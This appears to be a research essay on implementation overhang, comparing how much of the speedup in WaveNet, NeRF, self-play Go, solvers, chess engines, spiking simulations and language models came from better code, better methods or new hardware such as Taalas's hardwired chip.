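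The start-up Taalas has gone furthest. Its HC1 chip has a single language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, permanently wired into the silicon. According to the company's account in The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), a single transistor both stores a 4-bit weight and does the multiplication with it, so the chip never has to fetch a weight from memory. Ordinary rewritable memory on the same chip holds the user's text and small adjustments to the model.

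Taalas co-founder Ljubisa Bajic writes in a company statement, *The path to ubiquitous AI*, that the chip produces 17,000 tokens per second for one user, nearly ten times as many as the best alternative. He says the system costs a twentieth as much to build and uses a tenth of the power. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, written by a contractor for the company, lists about 2,000 tokens per second for Cerebras and 600 for Groq, two makers of specialised inference chips, on the same model.

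Storing weights in fewer bits accounts for a large part of HC1's lead. To produce one token for one user, a graphics processor has to read all the model's weights from memory. In 16-bit form the weights fill 16 billion bytes, so NVIDIA's Rubin, which reads 19.2 trillion bytes per second, could produce at most 1,200 tokens per second. With 4-bit weights the limit would be 4,800. Shorter weights also lower the quality of the answers. Bajic acknowledges that HC1, which stores its weights in 3 and 6 bits, gives somewhat worse answers than the same model on a graphics processor, so part of the gain falls outside implementation overhang.

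HC1 also compares best when the measure is speed for a single user. A graphics processor can read the weights once and use them for hundreds of users. Producing 17,000 tokens takes about 270 trillion operations, at two operations per parameter per token. That is 7 per cent of what Rubin can do in a second with 16-bit numbers. A Rubin serving many users could therefore produce more tokens in total than HC1, though it would use much more power than HC1's 200 watts.

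A chip with fixed weights can't train a model, and Jalapeño isn't designed to, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Both make a finished model cheaper to use, but they would do little for an algorithm that has to keep learning. Taalas is also limited by model size, since one HC1 holds 8 billion parameters and The Next Platform guesses that a 671-billion-parameter model would need around 35 cards. The chip maker AMD evidently sees promise in the method, as it acquired Taalas in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026).

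### Timings of a brain-like algorithm

All these AI chips are designed mainly to multiply matrices. Some researchers expect future AI to work more like the brain, where a neuron only occasionally sends a short pulse, or spike, to thousands of others. Neuroscientists have spent years speeding up simulations of such networks, and the simulations' speeds can be compared fairly on one fixed model.

The Potjans-Diesmann cortical microcircuit, published in 2014, is a model of the neurons under one square millimetre of the brain's surface. It has about 77,000 neurons and 300 million connections. A simulation advances all the neurons in steps of a tenth of a millisecond and delivers the spikes between steps. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025) collected the model's timings on many kinds of hardware in *Constructive community race*. Each simulation has to reproduce the same statistics of neural activity,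 so it can't gain speed by being less accurate.

| Year | Hardware | Speed compared with real time |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 6 SpiNNaker boards | 20 times slower |
| 2018 | 12 servers with ordinary processors | 2.5 times slower |
| 2018 | 1 graphics processor (Tesla V100) | 1.8 times slower |
| 2019 | 12 SpiNNaker boards | Equal |
| 2021 | 1 graphics processor (Titan RTX) | 1.4 times faster |
| 2022 | 2 servers with ordinary processors | 1.9 times faster |
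| 2022 | 345 programmable chips | 4 times faster |
| 2023 | 1 graphics processor (RTX 4090) | 3.7 times faster |
| 2023 | 35 programmable chips (neuroAIx) | 20 times faster |
| 2026 | 4 Graphcore IPUs | 22.7 times faster |

The fastest entry is about 450 times as fast as the slowest. It is only about 40 times as fast as the best result of 2018, and much of that gain came from newer hardware. Speed on ordinary and graphics processors has risen roughly in line with the number of transistors that fit on a chip. Senk and colleagues could not work out how much the software contributed, because old versions are hard to run on new machines.

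SpiNNaker is the clearest case of a speedup from better code. It is a neuromorphic machine, designed to imitate networks of neurons in real time. The first attempt to simulate the microcircuit on it ran 20 times slower than real time because the program divided the work badly among the cores. A year later, *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) reported a version that reached real time on the same type of chip. It used twice as many boards, so each board did about ten times as much work per second. Even on hardware built for a family of algorithms, a first program can run at a tenth of the speed per board that a later version reaches.

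The programmable chips in the table are FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays), whose circuits a user can rewire after manufacture. neuroAIx uses FPGAs with special circuits for routing spikes. Its 35 chips ran the model about five times faster than an RTX 4090 despite having much older transistors, but used only about a third less energy per spike delivered. The program in *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* (2024) ran about 1.2 times faster than real time on a single FPGA.

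Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, set the current record without special circuits, using four IPUs, which are commercial machine-learning chips made by Graphcore. An IPU gives each of its many cores its own fast memory, which takes the same short time to read wherever the data are. They placed each connection's data on a core beside the neurons that receive the spike, so delivering the spike needed no outside memory. Using eight IPUs instead of four slowed the simulation to 15.6 times real time.

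Analogue chips could be far faster. BrainScaleS has a physical circuit for every neuron and runs 10,000 times faster than real time, but so far only a reduced version of the microcircuit fits on it. An analogue design also restricts the kinds of neurons and connections researchers can simulate.

These timings are a poor guide to the speed of learning, because the microcircuit's connections never change. Some programs save memory by generating the connections again whenever they need them, but this is impossible if each connection has learned its own strength. Senk and colleagues expect simulations that learn to run more slowly than those in the table.

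### Dense arithmetic and sparse activity

The microcircuit also helps to assess an objection to Steven Byrnes's 2023 estimate, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, that human-level AI could probably run on one gaming graphics card. A graphics processor reaches its peak speed only on dense matrix multiplication, where nearly every number matters, but brain activity is sparse. If a brain-like algorithm is sparse too, the card's advertised speed is a poor guide to how fast the algorithm would run.

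In the microcircuit, only about 25 of the 77,000 neurons fire in any one step. Each has around 3,900 outgoing connections, so the program has to add about 96,000 numbers. A dense multiplication over all possible pairs of neurons would take 5.9 billion multiplications, some 60,000 times as many operations, almost all of them by zero. Doing only the additions is more sensible, but the program then has to collect the numbers from scattered places in memory, which graphics processors do slowly.

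If updating one neuron takes ten operations, the RTX 4090 did about 30 billion useful operations per second when it ran the microcircuit, or only 0.04 per cent of its peak. The time taken to start kernels also limits speed. The fastest graphics-processor program starts four kernels per step, and each start takes at least 2.5 microseconds, so a step takes at least 10 microseconds. Each step represents 100 microseconds of brain time, so the program can run at most about ten times faster than real time, however fast its arithmetic.

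The objection is right for this kind of algorithm. Years of work by specialists have produced nothing close to the 2,500-fold gain that a utilisation of 0.04 per cent would suggest is possible. Moving from the RTX 4090 to four IPUs made the simulation about six times faster. A sparse new algorithm could use a tiny fraction of a graphics processor's capacity, yet engineers might be unable to make it much faster without a different chip.

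The objection is weaker against Byrnes's estimate, which concerns an AI that uses the brain's methods of learning but need not copy its spikes. Engineers might rewrite such a method in dense blocks, as they did with the delta rule. A mixture of experts is sparse but still suits the hardware, because the arithmetic within the parts it uses is dense. Nobody can tell whether a brain-like learning algorithm could be arranged in dense blocks until someone has written one down.

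### How long a custom chip takes

An existing chip can be used almost immediately. For the microcircuit on IPUs, compiling the program took about four seconds and preparing the connection tables took another 130. Writing the software takes far longer, but a programmer can correct a mistake the same day. FPGAs are less convenient because a new kind of neuron often requires regenerating the circuit design, but they don't require manufacturing a new chip.

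New silicon takes between a few months and a few years, depending on how much of the design already exists.

| Project | Period measured | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Taalas, a new model on its existing chip design | From weights to working cards | 2 months |
| Taalas, the first chip | From founding the company to the launch | 2.5 years |
| Google's first TPU | From design to deployment | 15 months |
| OpenAI's Jalapeño | From initial design to tape-out | 9 months |
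| OpenAI's Jalapeño | From hiring the team to tape-out | 16 months |

Taalas says it can change models in two months, because only two of the chip's metal layers differ from one model to the next. This applies only to models that the chip's design already supports. The first chip took 24 people and $30 million, which is little by the industry's standards but more than most research groups have.

OpenAI says it took nine months to bring its Jalapeño chip to tape-out, when the designers send the finished plans to the factory. It believes this is a record for an advanced chip of this kind, and gives part of the credit to its own AI models. Designing a custom chip from scratch usually takes a year and a half to two years, according to *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* (Shilov, 2026). SemiAnalysis counts 16 months for Jalapeño because it starts counting in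 mid-2024, when OpenAI began to hire the team.

After tape-out, the company still has to manufacture and test the chip, then make enough of them to be useful. OpenAI expected to have only a limited number of Jalapeño systems by the end of 2026 and more in 2027, which would put the first small deployment about two and a half years after the first hiring.

The algorithm has to stay much the same while the chip is designed and built. Google tried to make the TPU flexible enough for the networks of 2015 as well as those of 2013, which meant giving up some specialisation. Researchers who still change their method every week have to wait until it settles before they start designing a chip. A team that settled on an algorithm in December 2026 and took 15 months, as Google did, would have its own chips in March 2028. Until then, it could speed up the algorithm only by writing better code for chips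 already on sale.

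## Methods followed from first demonstration to mature system

For a few methods, people published enough timings during development to show roughly how much of the total speedup came from code, algorithms and hardware.

### WaveNet

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced WaveNet in September 2016, a neural network that generates speech as raw sound, one sample at a time. A sample is a single measurement of the sound wave, and one second of WaveNet's speech had 16,000 of them. Its speech sounded more natural than that of earlier systems, but early versions took hours to generate one second of audio, according to *WaveNet*, DeepMind's short history of the project.

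WaveNet computes each audio sample from the ones before it. Training is still quick, because the whole recording already exists and the chip can process thousands of positions at once. Generating speech is extremely slow because the program has to finish one sample before it can start the next. A graphics processor does a tiny amount of arithmetic, waits, and repeats this 16,000 times for each second of speech. The gains described here are all in the speed of generation.

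The first public implementations of WaveNet also repeated a lot of work. Each layer combines two values from the layer below, a current one and an older one, and the distance between them doubles with each layer. With ten layers, each new sample depends on 1,024 earlier ones through a tree of 1,023 intermediate values. These implementations recomputed the whole tree for every sample, although they had already computed all but ten of its values for earlier samples. *Fast Wavenet Generation Algorithm* (Paine, Khorrami and colleagues, 2016), which appeared two months after WaveNet, stored the old values in queues, one per layer, and computed only the ten new ones.

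In this example, caching removes about 99 per cent of the arithmetic without changing the output, so it makes sense to count it as better code. Ramachandran, Paine and colleagues (2017) measured a speedup of up to 21 times in *Fast Generation for Convolutional Autoregressive Models*. The time fell less than the arithmetic partly because the graphics processor had been doing much of the repeated work in parallel. For PixelCNN++, a network that generates images in a similar way, the speedup reached 183 times when the program produced many images at once, because the old code was already using the chip's full capacity.

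The next obstacle was the time needed to start kernels. *Deep Voice* (Arık, Chrzanowski and colleagues, 2017) describes work at the Chinese technology company Baidu on a 40-layer WaveNet. To keep up with real time, the network had to produce a sample every 60 microseconds, which left 1.5 microseconds per layer, but starting one kernel could take as long as 50 microseconds. Arık and colleagues estimated that a program written in the usual way, with a separate kernel for each operation, would run about 1,000 times slower than real time on a graphics processor.

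They got better results from an ordinary processor, whose cache could hold the entire network. Their hand-written program ran up to 400 times faster than earlier WaveNet code, for which they cite the cached version by Paine and colleagues. But the 40-layer network still reached only two-thirds of real-time speed. Smaller networks ran in real time but sounded worse. Listeners rated one 3.35 out of 5, compared with 3.94 for the large one.

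In *Efficient Neural Audio Synthesis*, Kalchbrenner, Elsen and colleagues (2018) give the cleanest measurement of how much faster better code alone could make an algorithm. On a P100, an NVIDIA graphics processor from 2016, WaveNet generated about 170 samples per second with ordinary code in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. Each sample took at least 60 operations, and starting each operation took five microseconds, so the program could not have exceeded 3,300 samples per second, however fast its arithmetic. They replaced the TensorFlow code with a single kernel (a program that runs on the graphics processor), which loads the network's weights into the chip's fastest storage once and runs until the sentence is finished. It generated 8,000 samples per second, 47 times as many on the same chip.

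That was still only a third of real-time speed, because by then the WaveNet team had improved the sound quality by raising the output to 24,000 samples per second. Google had already tried another method, called distillation, in which one trained network teaches another. *Parallel WaveNet* (van den Oord, Li and colleagues, 2017) used a trained WaveNet to teach a second network that generates all its samples at once. The second network, the student, turns a string of random noise into speech of the same length. The original WaveNet, the teacher, then estimates how probable each sample is, given the samples before it. It can do this quickly because the student's audio already exists, as a recording does in training. The student adjusts its weights to raise the probability that the teacher assigns to its speech. A further term in the training formula rewards variety, because without it the student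 would produce only the most probable sound, which is close to silence.

The student generated over 500,000 samples per second on a P100, compared with 172 for the original network, and listeners rated both at 4.41 out of 5. This speedup of about 2,900 times comes from a different network, so strictly speaking none of it is implementation overhang. However, the baseline of 172 came from code that cached old values but still started its operations one by one. Kalchbrenner and colleagues later got 8,000 samples per second from the original design, and the student is only about 62 times faster than that. Good code could therefore have made the original network about 47 times faster, leaving only the remaining factor of 62 to the new network.

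Kalchbrenner and colleagues also designed a simpler network, WaveRNN, that needs 5 operations per sample, compared with 60 for WaveNet. It generated 1,600 samples per second in ordinary code and 96,000 with a single kernel, and listeners heard no significant difference from WaveNet. The new network made generation 9 to 12 times faster, depending on which code one compares, and the new code made it another 60 times faster.

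The distilled network began serving Google Assistant in October 2017, about 13 months after WaveNet's publication. *WaveNet launches in the Google Assistant* (van den Oord and Walters, 2017) reported that it was 1,000 times faster than the original and took 50 milliseconds to generate a second of speech. The service ran on Google's TPUs, but the chips explain little of the gain, since 500,000 samples per second on a P100 GPU also works out at about 50 milliseconds. A 1,000-fold speedup implies that the original took 50 seconds for each second of speech, not hours, so DeepMind must have compared the network with a version of WaveNet that was already much improved.

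Together, the 21-fold gain from caching and the 47-fold gain from the single kernel make a speedup of about 1,000 times from code alone, within 17 months. This is close to a commenter's guess in the 2014 LessWrong discussion of 1,000 times in perhaps two years. The combined figure is rough because the two tests used different chips and network sizes, and the first baseline was a public copy of WaveNet rather than DeepMind's own program. WaveNet was also unusually well suited to this kind of speedup because it ran a very large number of steps with very little work in each.

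The original design eventually ran in real time. NVIDIA's *Nv-Wavenet* describes single-kernel programs that run Baidu's 40-layer network at more than 24,000 samples per second on a V100, the chip that followed the P100. NVIDIA's code could generate 26 sentences at once at that speed. By then Google had replaced the design in its product, so the fast code mainly helped people who preferred the original because it was simpler to train.

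### Neural radiance fields

A neural radiance field, or NeRF, is a network that learns a single scene from photographs and can then draw it from new angles. The version in *NeRF* (Mildenhall, Srinivasan and colleagues, March 2020) takes a position in space and a viewing direction, and returns the colour and density at that point. To compute one pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera into the scene, runs the network at many points along the ray and adds up the colours. In training, it compares the computed pixels with the photographs and corrects the network.

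Training NeRF took one to two days per scene on a V100, according to the review *Neural Rendering and Its Hardware Acceleration* (2024). In January 2022, 22 months after NeRF, *Instant Neural Graphics Primitives with a Multiresolution Hash Encoding* (Müller, Evans and colleagues, 2022) introduced a program, usually called Instant-NGP, that reached slightly better quality in 15 seconds on an RTX 3090, a newer gaming card. The total speedup, including the change of hardware, is roughly 6,000 to 12,000 times.

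Most of the original network's work was storing the scene. Instant-NGP stores it in tables of adjustable numbers instead. It lays 16 grids of increasing fineness over the scene and keeps two numbers for each grid point. For any position, the program looks up the surrounding grid points at every level, blends their numbers and passes the result to a much smaller network. The finest grids have more points than the tables have entries, so a formula called a hash function assigns several points to the same entry. This causes little trouble because when a point on a visible surface shares an entry with a point in empty air, the surface point affects training much more, so the entry ends up with numbers that suit the surface.

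Müller and colleagues also ran the old type of network in their new program, which allows part of the gain to be separated.

| Version | Training time | Average image quality (decibels, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original NeRF | 1–2 days | 31.0 |
| Old network in the new program | 5 minutes | 30.1 |
| Instant-NGP | 5 seconds | 29.3 |
| Instant-NGP | 15 seconds | 31.4 |

The old network, run in the new program, needed five minutes to reach a quality that Instant-NGP passed somewhere between 5 and 15 seconds. The Instant-NGP paper therefore credits the tables and smaller network, both changes of method, with a speedup of 20 to 60 times. Each training step became about 5 times faster (6 milliseconds instead of 30), and the rest of the gain came from needing fewer steps.

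That leaves a factor of roughly 290 to 580 between the original program and the five-minute version. Müller and colleagues report that their fused kernels, which run all the layers of a small network in one go, are about 10 times faster than simple Python code. The remaining factor of 29 to 58 must come from the faster card, the slightly lower quality and a better way of choosing points along each ray. Instant-NGP keeps a coarse map of which parts of the scene are empty and doesn't run the network there. Müller and colleagues did not measure the gain from this separately, and wrote that it needed its own study.

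Li, Tancik and Kanazawa (2022), in *NerfAcc*, come close to providing one. They trained a network of the original kind with the same trick of skipping empty and hidden space, on a graphics card from about the same time as the V100. Training took 52 minutes on average and gave slightly better images than the original. That is 28 to 55 times faster, which matches the leftover factor more closely than should be expected from such rough estimates. The gain came from discarding points, and in one test scene, a toy bulldozer made of Lego, the program could discard 98 per cent of them by the end of training.

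I count skipping empty space as a better method rather than better code, because the program has to learn where the empty space is, and because Li and colleagues also replaced the original's two networks with one. This is a judgement. The discarded points contribute almost nothing to the picture, so a strict reader might call it the same algorithm without the wasted work.

Müller and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on another task, training a network to reproduce one very large photograph. On a panorama of Tokyo, the earlier method ACORN took 36.9 hours to reach a given quality, and Instant-NGP reached the same quality in 2.5 minutes, almost 900 times faster. They attribute a factor of about 10 to fused kernels and much of the remaining factor of about 90 to the smaller network.

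*Direct Voxel Grid Optimization* (2021), which came from a different group two months before Instant-NGP, also stored the scene in a grid. It trained in 15 minutes per scene, about 100 to 200 times faster than the original NeRF. For the 20 months before that, NeRF users had mostly accepted training times of many hours, although the method was popular and very wasteful.

The fast code spread quickly. Müller and colleagues released a version of their kernels that Python programs could call. By late 2022, Li and colleagues could train an Instant-NGP model from Python in 4.5 minutes, as fast as the original program, which was written entirely in NVIDIA's low-level language. They also cut the training of a NeRF for moving scenes from two days to about an hour. *Neural Rendering and Its Hardware Acceleration* describes a custom chip design that trains a scene in 1.6 seconds, 41 to 248 times faster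 than the programs its designers compared it with. Those programs must have taken between one and seven minutes, so they were already fast.

### Self-play Go

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play the board game Go at a superhuman level purely by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaZero, did the same for chess and the Japanese game shogi. Before each move, each program searches through possible continuations, guided by a neural network. The network then learns to predict which moves the search ranked highest and who won the game.

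AlphaZero's main Go run used 5,000 TPUs for several days, or about 41 TPU-years. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of the method, used 2,000 V100s for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. KataGo, the program described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), surpassed ELF after 19 days on about 27 V100s. That took 1.4 GPU-years, about one-fiftieth of ELF's total. Both projects used V100s, so none of the gain came from hardware.

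Nearly all the improvements Wu lists are changes of method. One of the most important changes deals with a conflict between the network's two tasks. Learning to predict the winner requires many games, because each game gives only one result, and this favours quick, shallow searches. But learning to choose moves requires deep searches. AlphaZero used 800 steps of search for every move as a compromise. KataGo searches deeply on a random quarter of the moves and quickly on the others, and it learns to choose moves only from the deep searches. At the start of training, the limits were 600 and 100 steps, an average of 225 per move, so a game needed less than a third as much searching as one of AlphaZero's.

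KataGo also learns to predict who will own each point on the board at the end and the winning margin. If the network misjudges one corner, the training feedback identifies that corner, whereas AlphaZero's network gets only the result of the game. Other changes let the network take the whole board into account at once and stop it from learning bad moves that the search tried only to explore. Wu also started with a small network and moved to larger ones as training went on. The first network needed about a twenty-fourth as much arithmetic as the last, judging by the number and width of their layers.

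Wu removed the main techniques one at a time in shorter training runs and found that they contributed similar amounts. There was no comparable test of the code. If ELF's program used its chips poorly, some of the 50-fold gain came from better code, but the published figures don't show how much. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), which builds on KataGo, likewise attributes the savings to search, training and network design, and warns that the same techniques may suit chess less well than Go.

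KataGo's developers gave up much of the saving in computing to make the program stronger. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), later KataGo networks used the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one V100, compared with 513 for the run that beat ELF. This was almost 30 times as much computing as that run, and more than half of what ELF had used.

### Thirty years of solvers

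WaveNet, NeRF and self-play Go were young methods whose first versions had obvious faults. Older fields better show what happens after such faults are fixed. Mathematical-programming solvers are a good example because companies have sold them for decades and people can still run the old versions. These programs find the cheapest or most profitable plan, such as a timetable for an airline's crews, that satisfies a list of constraints. The hardest common type of problem they solve is the mixed-integer program, in which some quantities must be whole numbers.

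*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch et al., 2022) compared solvers from the start and end of that period on the same machines. On mixed-integer problems, the new software was about 50 times faster on average. Hardware had also become about 20 times faster, so the total speedup was about 1,000 times. On problems without whole-number restrictions, the new software was only about 9 times faster. These averages leave out much of the progress because they can't include problems that the old solvers never finished.

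Other estimates are far higher. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites Koch and colleagues, among others, for total gains of three to six orders of magnitude. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) gives a speedup of 780,000 times from software alone between 1991 and 2015. That is 76 per cent a year for 24 years, compared with 23 per cent a year for a factor of 50 over 19 years.

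The longer period includes the 1990s, when developers first built many known mathematical ideas into their products, which may explain part of the difference. The choice of test problems also matters. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that the head of Gurobi, which sells solvers, designed and analysed a widely used comparison and had a reason to show large gains. But that comparison stopped slow runs after a fixed time, which made the old solvers look better than they were.

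None of these figures separates the speedup due to better code from the speedup due to better methods. The main causes listed in *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* are mathematical, such as better ways to rule out large groups of possible answers and to simplify a problem before solving it. But *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), which covers the commercial solvers from 1990 to 2019, credits implementation as well as mathematics. It illustrates how much implementation matters with the ellipsoid method, whose running time is guaranteed not to grow too quickly with the size of the problem, but which nobody has managed to implement in a way that works well in practice. Solvers instead use new versions of the much older simplex method, which has no such guarantee.

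A related test covers SAT solvers, which look for a way to make a logical formula true. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran solvers from 2019 on computers from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reports that the two combinations solved a similar number of problems, so twenty years of better software helped about as much as twenty years of better hardware.

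### Chess engines on old computers

In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a LessWrong post from August 2020, finds that with modern software a computer as small as a 486, an ordinary desktop processor available in 1994, could have done the same. The post puts the gain from better software at about two orders of magnitude in computing power, or ten years of hardware progress.

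The sequel, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, rates the chess program Stockfish 8 at about 3,400 on the Elo scale when it runs on a computer from 2020, and about 3,000 on a desktop computer from 1997. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 10 points out of 11. The sequel widens the estimate to between two and three orders of magnitude.

Both posts call this a hardware overhang, but probably only a small part of it is implementation overhang. Chess programmers found ways to store the board that save a few processor cycles per move, but they also improved how programs judge positions and decide which lines to ignore, and these changes affect which moves the program plays. The original post also found that chess programs built on neural networks lose more strength on slow computers than traditional programs do, so the estimate depends on which modern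 program is run on old hardware.

Running new software on old machines doesn't show how well old software runs on new ones. An engine from the 1990s might not make full use of a modern computer, because its programmers never had so much memory or so many cores. In that case, some of the apparent progress in software would come from adapting to larger machines. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* therefore proposes testing an old and a new engine on both old and new hardware. Such results were hard to find. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* found a 1997 engine, Fritz 5.32, on a standard rating list, but only with a rating from an old computer.

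The first post suggests that future algorithms will use today's hardware two to three orders of magnitude better. Chess is weak evidence for that because it is a single game with a clear measure of success, and programmers improved their chess programs in small steps over more than two decades.

### How uneven progress is

Chess and solvers may not be typical even of well-studied problems. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, traced the history of algorithms through 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers. They grouped algorithms into families that solve the same problem. About half of the families had improved little or not at all. Most of the others improved at least as fast as hardware, at least on problems of moderate size.

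The speedup from a better algorithm can depend greatly on the size of the problem. Suppose one method for handling *n* items takes *n*² steps and a better one takes *n* × log₂ *n*. With 1,000 items, the better method needs about 100 times fewer steps, and with a billion items, about 33 million times fewer. In MIT's *How quickly do algorithms improve?*, Thompson says better algorithms matter substantially more than better hardware once problems reach billions or trillions of data points.

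*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found a pace similar to that of the SAT test. Gains from algorithms were 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from hardware, and they came gradually over years. Sudden speedups like those of WaveNet and NeRF seem to happen in roughly the first two years after a method appears, when few people have tried to make it fast.

In the table below, the entries for code depend on several judgements. WaveNet's share includes caching, and would be 47 times without it. NeRF's share covers only the fused kernels. If skipping empty space also counted as code, the share would rise to several hundred times, but that figure would include any gain from the newer graphics card. For Go, the low share of code is a guess based on Wu's list of changes. WaveNet's total is the gain from caching multiplied by the gain from distillation, although the two came from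 different tests.

| Method | Total gain | Part due to code | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaveNet, generating speech | About 60,000 times | About 1,000 times | 14 months to the distilled network, 17 to the fastest code for the original |
| NeRF, training on one scene | 6,000–12,000 times | About 10 times | 22 months |
| Self-play Go, training | About 50 times | Not measured, probably small | About 2 years |
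| Mixed-integer solvers | About 1,000 times, of which 20 from hardware | An unknown part of the other 50 | 19 years |
| Chess engines, hardware held fixed | 100–1,000 times | Unknown, probably a small part | 23 years |

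## How much engineering contributed to cheaper language models

Companies have spent far more on large language models than on WaveNet, NeRF or Go programs, and researchers have studied the models' falling cost more closely. Several people have estimated how quickly the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls. Nearly all the estimates count operations instead of hours or dollars, so a kernel that does the same operations in half the time doesn't change the result. By a strict count, FlashAttention would even look less efficient, because it does extra arithmetic. The estimates therefore measure the combined gain from better algorithms and better data, and the saving from better code has to be estimated from other evidence.

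### What the yearly estimates measure

Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing needed to reach a given perplexity halved about every eight months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, and about 22,000 over the whole period. Ho's later review for the research group Epoch AI, *The Least Understood Driver of AI* (2026), gives a wide 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year.

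People use language models for more than predicting text, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measures ability by test scores. Most tests are informative for only a few years, because early models score almost nothing and later ones get nearly everything right. The paper therefore puts the models' abilities and the tests' difficulties on one numerical scale, so that models can be compared even if they never took the same test. By its main method, the training computation needed for a given ability fell by a factor of 6 a year, with a range of 2 to 50 across families of models. Two other methods gave factors of 10 and 20.

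MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an even higher figure. It follows the cheapest model to reach each level of ability between 2023 and 2025. The cost of matching an earlier model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, depending on how one averages the levels. Later developers have an advantage because they can train a small model on the output of a large one, and the estimate leaves out the large model's training. DistilBERT, a small copy of BERT made this way, kept 97 per cent of BERT's ability and took 3 per cent of the computing. Aaron Scher, who made the estimate, expected the cost to fall by a factor of about 20 in the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

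Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate was a factor of about 4 per year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes his definition, which is the only one here that includes running a model more efficiently on the same hardware.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in training computation | What stays fixed | Includes better code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8 times | Perplexity | No |
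| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | Ability on the combined tests | No |
| MIRI, 2025 | 16–60 times | Score on an average of tests | No |
| Amodei, 2025 | 4 times | Performance on tasks such as coding | Yes |

Anson Ho's best guess is now that language models become about 10 times more efficient each year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50 times. He finds this rate hard to explain, because it implies that DeepSeek-V3 is about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two networks look fairly similar. He suspects that better data explains much of the difference, and that a few changes of method save more compute as training runs grow.

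Ho also accepts the criticism that the 2024 study assumed every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. If the better laboratories also ran the larger training jobs, the analysis could have failed to separate the effects of size and date, and the true rate of improvement might be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

The most recent statement from inside a company suggests that algorithmic progress has been fast. Kaplan (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, said it had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Public estimates of their training compute were typically too high, so estimates of algorithmic progress based on those figures are too low.

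Kaplan's claim is about what finished models can do, which depends on more than how well they predict text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of errors in predicting text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The article presents this as an example of what reinforcement learning can add after pretraining. Reinforcement learning changes what the network learns, so its benefits are not implementation overhang.

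### Taking a modern model apart

Fitting trends to published models can't show which inventions produced the gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out by removing improvements from a small modern transformer and measuring how many more operations it then needed to reach the same loss.

Most of the improvements were minor. A newer activation function (the fixed curve between matrix multiplications) reduced the number of operations needed by a factor of 1.17, and a better way of encoding each token's position reduced it by a factor of 1.44. Rescaling the network's intermediate numbers before each main step instead of after it gave a factor of 1.87, and a simpler way of rescaling them gave 1.09. AdamW, the usual rule for adjusting the parameters, gave a factor of 1.67 over plain gradient descent. The choice of schedule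 for shrinking the adjustments during training made less than 5 per cent difference. Together, all the changes tested reduced the number of operations by less than a factor of 10.

The savings also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer, close to the 2017 original, by reversing four of the improvements at once. Multiplying the separate savings predicts that the modern version should need 3.55 times fewer operations, but it needed only 1.33 times fewer. When they started from an LSTM, the product of the separate gains was 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. They compare this to testing a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't fit it. The test would therefore exaggerate the value of the modern engine. Multiplying published gains from separate papers risks the same overestimate.

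The LSTM comparison also depended on the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues fitted this formula to their results:

loss = 1.9 + *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

*C* is the number of training operations, and 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, since text is never fully predictable. The exponent *α* was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's loss falls faster as *C* grows, and each tenfold increase in its computing multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as many operations as the transformer to reach an easy target loss, and 29 times as many to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the fit to the training runs of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. The retro transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one, so the later improvements reduce the computing needed by roughly the same factor at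 any scale.

Another change, which matters more in large runs, was in how teams divide a fixed computing budget between a larger network and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into the network. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that the network and the text should grow at the same rate. The difference between the two recommendations is small in the runs that Kaplan's team tested and grows in larger ones.

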